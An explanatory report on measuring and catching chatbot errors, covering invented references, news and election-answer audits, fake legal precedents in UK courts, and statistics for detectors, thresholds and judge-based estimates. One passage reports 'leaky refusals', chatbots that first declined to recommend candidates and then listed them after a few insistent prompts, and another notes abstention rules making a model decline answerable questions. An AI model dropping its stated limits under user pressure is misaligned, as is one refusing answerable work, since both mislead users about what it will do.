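Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in all of 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. They consider this a lower bound because the search tolerated misspellings and checked only titles, so it would miss a reference that gives a real title with the wrong authors.

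The estimate also assumes that ordinary failures stayed at their old level. If authors now more often cite work too new to be in the indexes, some of the excess would be real references. But other evidence suggests that language models are the main cause. Invented references were more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which collect references automatically.

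These rates are far below the 19.9% to 91.4% that Zhao and colleagues cite from experiments that ask models for references. Most published references probably still come from people, and some authors remove the bad ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models invent references when asked for them, but ten commercial models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any.

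### Where invented references appear

Invented references were most common in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers by one author or a small team. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last authors with 62% fewer earlier publications than the last authors on comparable papers. The invented references tended to credit prominent researchers. Named authors who were real people had published 69% more than those credited in comparable real references.

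Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few careless authors do not cause most of the problem. On arXiv, the share of papers with some, but no more than 10%, of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Their conclusion is convincing for arXiv but weaker for SSRN, where the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2.0 points. If reference lists are about equally long, that increase adds at least 1.0 percentage point to the share of unmatched references on SSRN, roughly half of the total excess there.

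### What moderators and journals removed

By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in papers that arXiv's moderators rejected were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Still, an estimated 78.8% of invented references were in papers the moderators accepted. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected the papers containing the rest for other faults.

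Journals seem to have removed an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure covers only accepted papers, so it excludes invented references that disappeared because a journal rejected the paper. It could also be too high if some of the unmatched references were real works, which an editor had no reason to remove. Rates were clearly lower in the highest-impact journals and clearly higher in the lowest-impact ones, with no consistent trend in between.

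A title search before publication would have flagged most of these references, and a person could then have examined the few that failed. Other methods can narrow down which citations are likely to be invented without using an index. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covers 69,557 citations and reports that keeping only those that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. A classifier that used only the text of a citation had an AUROC of 0.83 on models it had not been trained on, partly because invented citations list fewer authors. For a published paper, though, looking up the title is simpler and more reliable.

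Searching for a cited paper does not show whether it supports the claim attached to it. If the trial summary cited the genuine trial report for its figure of 412 patients, the reference would pass even if the report did not support that figure. Zhao and colleagues believe that such misuse of real sources is more common than invented titles. Finding this misuse requires reading the source, as a judge model does when it checks claims against a document.

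The search may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that other papers cite but no one seems to have written. An author who sees such an entry may take it as proof that the work exists.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

Most chatbot answers contain nothing as easy to look up as a title, so auditors have to read them. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers, in 14 languages, came from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that would materially affect the answer's quality.

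That figure includes missing links, missing context and opinions presented as facts, so it is not a hallucination rate. The last column below covers only the question about factual accuracy and is calculated from the study's published counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
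| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual inaccuracy. Many of its answers named a broadcaster as their source without a link, which makes a claim hard to check but not necessarily false. Gemini did worse than the others on direct quotes, which the journalists rated separately.

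Readers would also miss some errors in a quick comparison with the source. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but researchers had recorded 219 events and examined only 29 in detail, so the correct figure is 25 of 29.

Journalists reported that fully checking one answer could take several hours, so few users are likely to check the answers they receive this way. At two hours each, checking all 2,709 answers would take more than 5,400 hours. The study doesn't show how the broadcasters' own articles would fare under the same criteria. It is also a poor guide to current assistants, because all four companies have had well over a year to change their products. The share of answers that the BBC rated as having a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing.

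### Chatbot answers about voting

Several organisations tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The best-known study, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven AI services using common Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

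The US broadcaster NPR covered the study in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), which brought it national attention. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, Anthropic objected that the researchers had put some questions to Claude through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results. The comparison was internal, so it does not fully settle how often an ordinary Claude user would have received a wrong answer.

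For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June, five of them through developer interfaces. They first compiled complete answers from official sources for ten states. A language model then flagged possible faults, and seven analysts made the final decisions. In English, 12% of answers to ordinary voter questions were wrong or outdated, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed. The share of answers that were complete and accurate was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. The researchers had chosen states where voting rules had recently changed or been disputed, so the rates of faulty answers are probably higher than the national average.

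For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) requested guides for addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not give the voter's congressional district and about 11% gave the wrong one, or 22% of the guides that named a district. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named none. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes another audit, by the company Forum AI.

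| Audit | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Wrong or outdated fact about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Wrong or outdated answer, in English | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Wrong, outdated or incomplete answer, in English | 29% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

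The audits used different questions, models, dates and definitions, so the table does not show whether chatbots improved or got worse during the year. None of the figures is a rate for all the election questions people ask.

The Post's examples also show how checks can fail. Google said that its systems automatically compare claims about elections with trusted data, yet AI Mode placed a Maryland address in the wrong district and told the voter that a retiring congressman was seeking re-election. In Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a wrong district from a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated, so comparing the answer with that website would have made it look correct. Each state's official lookup tool should have given the right district for the address.

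### A precedent that does not exist

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a child for an offence allegedly committed at age 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) summarises the case from the High Court's judgment, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*. The prosecutor's written record referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*, and gave a full citation, but no such decision exists. Six days later, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute. The child's lawyers did not find the mistake until October, after the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) disclosed the record.

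The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the Guardian's story.

The CPS already required a person to check any AI output, and a second official had approved the decision, but neither safeguard ensured that anyone looked up the citation. Entering its number in a free database of judgments would have taken less than a minute. This was not the first such case, as the title of Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) indicates. In February, the CPS had admitted that one of its lawyers cited nonexistent decisions in an extradition case.

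The same lookup would have exposed an invented ruling cited in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that a barrister built an argument on the ruling, which an AI had attributed to a senior judge. The judge in the case warned against relying on AI output "without verification".

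In another case from that article, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Neither a citation search nor a test of whether Copilot followed its instructions would find the problem, because the problem was the instructions. Someone could have compared the statement with the transcript or asked the mother to confirm every sentence, but only a record of the prompt would show what the officer had asked for.

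### What counts of cases leave out

Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a public tracker of false citations and other AI-related errors in UK courts. It had 76 entries in early September 2026 (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by late October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The prosecutor's case brought the total to 101. The count may have grown because false citations are becoming more common, because judges and lawyers are looking for them more carefully, or both.

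An error enters such a list only if someone notices it, a court or journalist mentions it, and the person who keeps the list finds out. Many lower courts never publish their decisions, and Lee told the Guardian that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg". Most of the errors reported this year came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. Nobody knows how many filings these people or lawyers prepared with AI, so the reports do not show that people representing themselves make such errors more often than lawyers do.

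The total also depends on which cases are counted. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026, but it covered only England and Wales and included undisclosed AI use. Lee's tracker covers the whole UK and more than one year, and it includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, so some of its entries may not involve AI. People also make citation mistakes, and a wrong case number looks the same whether a person or a model produced it. Zhao and colleagues could subtract the error rate from before ChatGPT, but a list of individual cases has no such baseline.

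Case reports still help identify which safeguards failed, as in the prosecutor's case. They cannot show how often those safeguards work, because a false citation that a lawyer removes before filing does not appear in a judgment.

### Broken instructions

None of these audits or trackers counts broken instructions as a category. One reason is that readers of a published text rarely see the prompt. A court can discover that a precedent doesn't exist without seeing the prompt, but a reader would need it to know that a summary was supposed to have at most 60 words. The person who wrote the prompt may notice an overlong summary, but has little reason to report it.

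The clearest examples come from tests in which journalists wrote the prompts. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all five declined at first. Grok wrote that it "can't and won't" tell the user whom to vote for. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, four of the chatbots, including Grok, produced lists of candidates. The voting study calls such responses "leaky refusals". A check on Grok's first reply alone would have missed the problem, so a test of this rule needs to cover the whole conversation.

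Whether the lists broke a rule depends on the exact instructions each developer gave its model. Anthropic said Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in NPR's prompts, which implies that the company did not regard them as recommendations. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

The Post's request is easier to assess because the Post asked for a guide to all the races and candidates at an address. A guide that does not identify the congressional district does not fully meet that request. But if the chatbot could not work out the district, leaving it out was better than naming the wrong one, and a stricter test of compliance could have rewarded a guess.

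The European Broadcasting Union's study could have measured compliance with instructions on a larger scale. Its prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, and the researchers saved the links in every answer. They did not penalise answers that ignored the request, because they wanted to study how assistants treat news content. A short program could compare the saved links with a list of each broadcaster's web addresses and count how many answers cited the requested source, but a person would still have to judge whether using it had been possible.

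## Combining checks before release and estimating the errors that remain

Looking up a title finds an invented reference, and counting words finds an overlong summary, but neither check would find a wrong patient count. A company that wants to catch all three faults has to run several checks, decide what to do with flagged outputs, and estimate how many faults still reach readers.

Suppose the company now summarises 1,000 trial reports, and 50 of the summaries contain a false or unsupported claim. Its detector has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 10% of the sound summaries, so it flags 40 faulty summaries and 95 sound ones, 135 in all. Reviewers read the 135 and catch 60% of the 40 faulty ones, or 24. The other 16 are released along with the 10 that the detector missed, so 26 faulty summaries remain. The 60% is optimistic for hurried reviewers, since at least 65% of the primary care doctors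 missed each planted error.

### Cheap checks first

Verifier programs should run first, on every summary. They take almost no computation, and a summary that fails has to be rewritten, which would waste any earlier fact check. Comparing the claims with the trial report comes next, because it can catch even an error that the model always repeats. Generating repeated answers takes more computation and is most useful when there is no document to consult. A probe takes milliseconds, so a company that runs an open model can use one before the claim check. Human review comes last because people's time costs the most.

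A simple rule covers other cases. Suppose check A costs c_A per output and stops a share s_A of outputs, and check B costs c_B and stops s_B. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − s_A)c_B on average, which is less than the reverse order if

c_A / s_A < c_B / s_B.

A program that costs 0.001 cents per output checked and stops 5% of outputs costs 0.02 cents per output stopped. A claim check that costs 2 cents and stops 13.5% costs about 15 cents per output stopped, so the program goes first. This order assumes that each check stops the same share of outputs whether the other has already run or not.

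A fast check can also be used to select outputs for a more compute-intensive one. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports a test of this on FRANK, a collection of summaries with labelled errors. Running the compute-intensive detector on only the 10% of texts selected by a fast first score preserved most of that detector's accuracy, though the fast score is weak at detecting reasoning errors.

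A later version of *HalluScan*, which used 600 answers from four small models, reported a less favourable result. Its router sent 40% of the answers to an entailment model that needs little compute and the rest to methods that need several answers. This cut compute by a factor of about 1.7, but the AUROC dropped from 0.688 to 0.634. The abstract reports a 2.0-fold reduction with almost no loss, which conflicts with the figures in the body of the paper.

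*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that a cautious system can look reliable by passing almost everything on to the next check. If reviewers read all 1,000 summaries and still caught 60% of the faults, 20 faults would remain instead of 26, but they would have to read more than seven times as many summaries. A combined system's published error rate therefore means little without the number of outputs people had to read.

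### Repair, abstention or review

The right response to a flag depends on the fault. If a summary is too long, the model can shorten it, and the program can check the new version. If a claim contradicts the report, the model can rewrite it from the relevant passage. If the report doesn't show whether a claim is true, the system can delete the claim or abstain. Reviewers should get the cases where the detector may be wrong or a mistake would have serious consequences. Any rewritten text should go through all the checks again, because shortening a summary can make a claim false.

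Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often automatic repair goes wrong. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with excerpts from European guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that the guidelines seemed to refute. The researchers then examined all 606 claims flagged in the first pass and found that 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were mistakes by the verifier. The rest agreed with another source or a different version of the guidelines.

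After the rewriting, the final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors. The repair had introduced 17 of those errors, so it needs checking too. The paper reports a real error rate of 1.7% in the final answers, but this probably counts only errors that the verifier still flagged. A doctor's review of 100 accepted claims, done without seeing the verdicts, gave an estimated error rate of 3.2% for such claims, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The whole project cost $51.82 for 1,920 runs of the system, or less than 3 cents per run.

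Abstention also has a price. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with an automatic gate. The gate computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

where A is the agreement among three answers, P is their stability when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's words found in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

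Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, the gate let GPT-4o answer 70% of the questions, because the model consistently repeated one source. The instruction prevented all of these answers but also made GPT-4o decline one in ten answerable questions. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the combination had the same overall results as the instruction alone. It helped only GPT-3.5, whose accuracy rose from 94% to 96%.

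In another test with no supplied text, the gate blocked 98 to 100% of answers. This is partly by design. Without supplied text, C is zero, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of 2, and a correct answer from memory could easily fail.

### A second detector and shared misses

A second detector could examine the 865 summaries that passed the first. Suppose it also has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If m is each detector's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is

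m² + φ·m(1 − m).

With m = 0.2, this is 4% if the misses are independent and 20% if they are identical.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both detectors miss | Faults left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.56 | 6 or 7 | 24 |
| 1 | 10 | 26 |

The second detector may also send reviewers up to 86 more summaries that have no faults. Even if the two detectors miss faults independently, adding the second removes only five of the 26 remaining faults, because reviewers still miss 40% of what it finds. Having a second, independent reviewer read the original 135 summaries would help more, leaving 16 faults.

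The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a study in which models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did, so using different providers did not help. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Still, a majority vote of the three leading judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven, so more independent errors did not make up for weaker judges.

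Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarises such overlap as a number of effective votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

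Models also share errors on factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors one model repeats and those another repeats, but their questions were open-ended, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers to choose from.

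Combining detectors has had mixed results too. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three combinations of models gave steadier results than single models but never beat the best single model. *PARALLAX* (2026) combined four detectors that read the same hidden states and found no gain on the collections where it considers detection meaningful. By contrast, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 by combining several kinds of internal signal in models that describe images. This is some evidence for combining checks that use different information, such as a comparison with the report and a probe, although it comes from images rather than text.

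Repeating a check can help if it makes different mistakes each time. In the cardiology study, one run found 36 to 41% of the known hallucinations and three runs together found 71 to 80%, almost exactly what independent runs would find. However, people had labelled only the flagged claims and a sample of 100 others, so the known hallucinations presumably include few that every run missed.

A second detector can also recheck only the flagged summaries. With independent errors and the same rates as before, this would cut the reviewers' reading from 135 summaries to about 42 but raise the remaining faults from 26 to about 31. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used this arrangement to evaluate 2,989 answers. The first detector caught nearly everything, but only 36 to 57% of its flags were correct, so GPT-5 re-read each flagged answer. The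 paper states that GPT-5 shares no blind spot with the systems it audits because it belongs to a different model family, but Hossain and colleagues' results make that assumption doubtful.

### Setting a threshold from costs

When a detector returns a score, someone has to choose the level above which it flags an output. If p is the probability that the output is faulty, M the cost of a missed fault and F the cost of a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or

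p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed fault costs the company $500 and a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time. The threshold is then about 1%. But the reviewer's time costs $5 whether or not the summary is faulty, and reviewers catch only 60% of faults. A review is worth its cost only if p × 0.6 × $500 exceeds $5, which raises the threshold to about 1.7%.

The 865 summaries that passed the detector contain 10 faults, a rate of 1.2%, so reading all of them would cost more than it saves. Reading only the riskiest could still save money. If a lower threshold raised recall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 30%, reviewers would read 195 more summaries, five of them faulty, and catch three of the five. The extra reading would cost $975 and save $1,500. The decision depends on the fault rate among the extra summaries (2.6%), not the average among all that passed. By the same calculation, using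 a second detector to dismiss some of the flags would save about $470 in reviews but let through faults costing about $2,400.

A detector's score is rarely a probability. To convert it to one, the company can have people label a few hundred outputs, group them into bands by score, and calculate the share of faulty outputs in each band. The conversion holds only while the base rate of faults stays the same. If only 10 summaries in 1,000 were faulty instead of 50, a score that used to mean a 2.6% chance of a fault would mean about 0.5%, and reviewing those summaries would no longer be worthwhile.

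### Removing claims until an error level holds

Instead of sending a doubtful summary to a reviewer, the system can delete its least certain claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to choose the cut-off so that an output contains no false claim with a probability of at least 1 − α, where the user sets α. Their method has four steps:

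1. Collect n outputs, split them into claims, and give each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it recurs in five new answers.
2. Have people label every claim as true or false.
3. For each output, find the lowest cut-off at which all the surviving claims are true.
4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

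Suppose the claims in the trial summary score 0.9 for the year, 0.4 for "412 patients" and 0.3 for approval in Japan, and the summary's lowest safe cut-off is just above 0.4. With 50 labelled outputs and α = 0.1, the system uses the 46th-lowest of their safe cut-offs. A new output's safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions relative to those 50, so it has a 46/51 (90.2%) chance of being no higher than the one used. When it is no higher, every claim that survives is true.

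The proof requires the labelled and new outputs to be exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. The proof holds for any model and any confidence score, but the system must delete more claims if the score is poor. If over a tenth of the labelled summaries contained a false claim with the highest possible score, perhaps because the model always repeats it, the system could reach 90% only by deleting everything.

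Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections, treating unverifiable claims as false. Fewer than a third of the original biographies had no false claims. Deleting about half of the claims raised this share to around 80%. For answers to Google search questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share with no false claims by about 15 percentage points.

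The promised level is an average over possible calibration samples. Across repeated splits of the 50 prompts into calibration and test halves, the share of correct outputs varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The level is also an average over topics, so summaries about common drugs could be correct 98% of the time and those about rare drugs much less often. The guarantee does not cover omissions or constraints. For example, deleting the patient count avoids a false claim but breaks an instruction to include it.

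In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on biographies, mathematics and search questions, using models that had the relevant reference text. At strict levels, many outputs were empty or nearly empty, and the usual measure counts an empty output as correct. When they calibrated on GPT-4's claims but filtered text from a smaller model, correctness could fall below the promised level, especially in mathematics. Correctness also fell sharply when they replaced 10 to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored correctness to the promised level but produced many more empty outputs.

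These tests break the exchangeability assumption on purpose, so their results do not contradict the theorem. They show what could happen if the company changed its model, or moved from cancer drugs to vaccines, without labelling new summaries.

The same study found that a small entailment model scored claims about as well as much larger language models, and reports that it used more than 100 times less computation. The study's table implies a difference of about 29 times for a single call to GPT-OSS 20B, but some of the study's scores average five calls, which would make the difference larger.

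### Estimating the remaining faults from a sample

Thresholds, conformal filters and estimates of the remaining error rate all require some human labels, but nobody has to prepare a correct answer for each new output.

The simplest way to estimate the remaining fault rate is to check a random sample of released outputs carefully. If a share p of outputs is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so a clean sample of 300 is still compatible with a fault rate of about 1%. If the checkers catch only 60% of faults, the same result is compatible with a rate of about 1.7%. The sample has to include outputs that no detector flagged, because any faults the detectors missed are in those outputs.

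A judge model can examine far more outputs, but its flag rate is not the fault rate. The detector in the example flags 13.5% of summaries when 5% are faulty. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's rate with a small labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula

fault rate = J̄ − (1/m) Σ (J_j − H_j).

J̄ is the share of a large set of outputs that the judge flags. In the labelled sample of m outputs, J_j is 1 if the judge flags output j, H_j is 1 if people find it faulty, and each is 0 otherwise. The sum measures how much the judge overcounts or undercounts faulty outputs.

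Suppose the judge flags 13.8% of 10,000 summaries. In a random sample of 400 other summaries, it flags 54 (13.5%), while people find 20 faulty (5%). The judge overcounts by 8.5 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate of the faulty share is 13.8% − 8.5% = 5.3%.

This removes the bias but does not always make the estimate more precise. A refined version, PPI++, uses H̄ + λ(J̄ − J̄_s), where H̄ and J̄_s are the human and judge rates in the sample and λ is the weight given to the judge. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points, calculated from the paper's variance formulas for a true fault rate of 5%.

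| Estimate | Judge with 80% recall, 10% false alarms | Judge with 90% recall, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | ±2.1 | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 | ±1.3 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±1.9 | ±1.2 |

The basic formula gives a less precise estimate with the weaker judge than with no judge, because the judge's many false alarms add noise. With the better judge, 400 labels are about as informative as 1,150 labels without a judge.

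The results in the table are consistent with a rule of thumb from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). By this rule, a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The weaker judge is almost exactly at 0.2, and the better one is at 0.73. Arawjo's software reports no results with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low when faults are rare. At a fault rate of 5%, a random sample of 15 outputs has a 46% chance of containing no faults.

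Reusing one model's labels for another can give wrong error estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J = recall + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of the other class that the judge classifies correctly. On biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The older Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a small difference in the judge's accuracy between models can cause a large error in the estimate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing labels between two models made the more accurate one look clearly worse. If the company switches to a new model for its summaries, it should label a sample of the new model's output before comparing fault rates.
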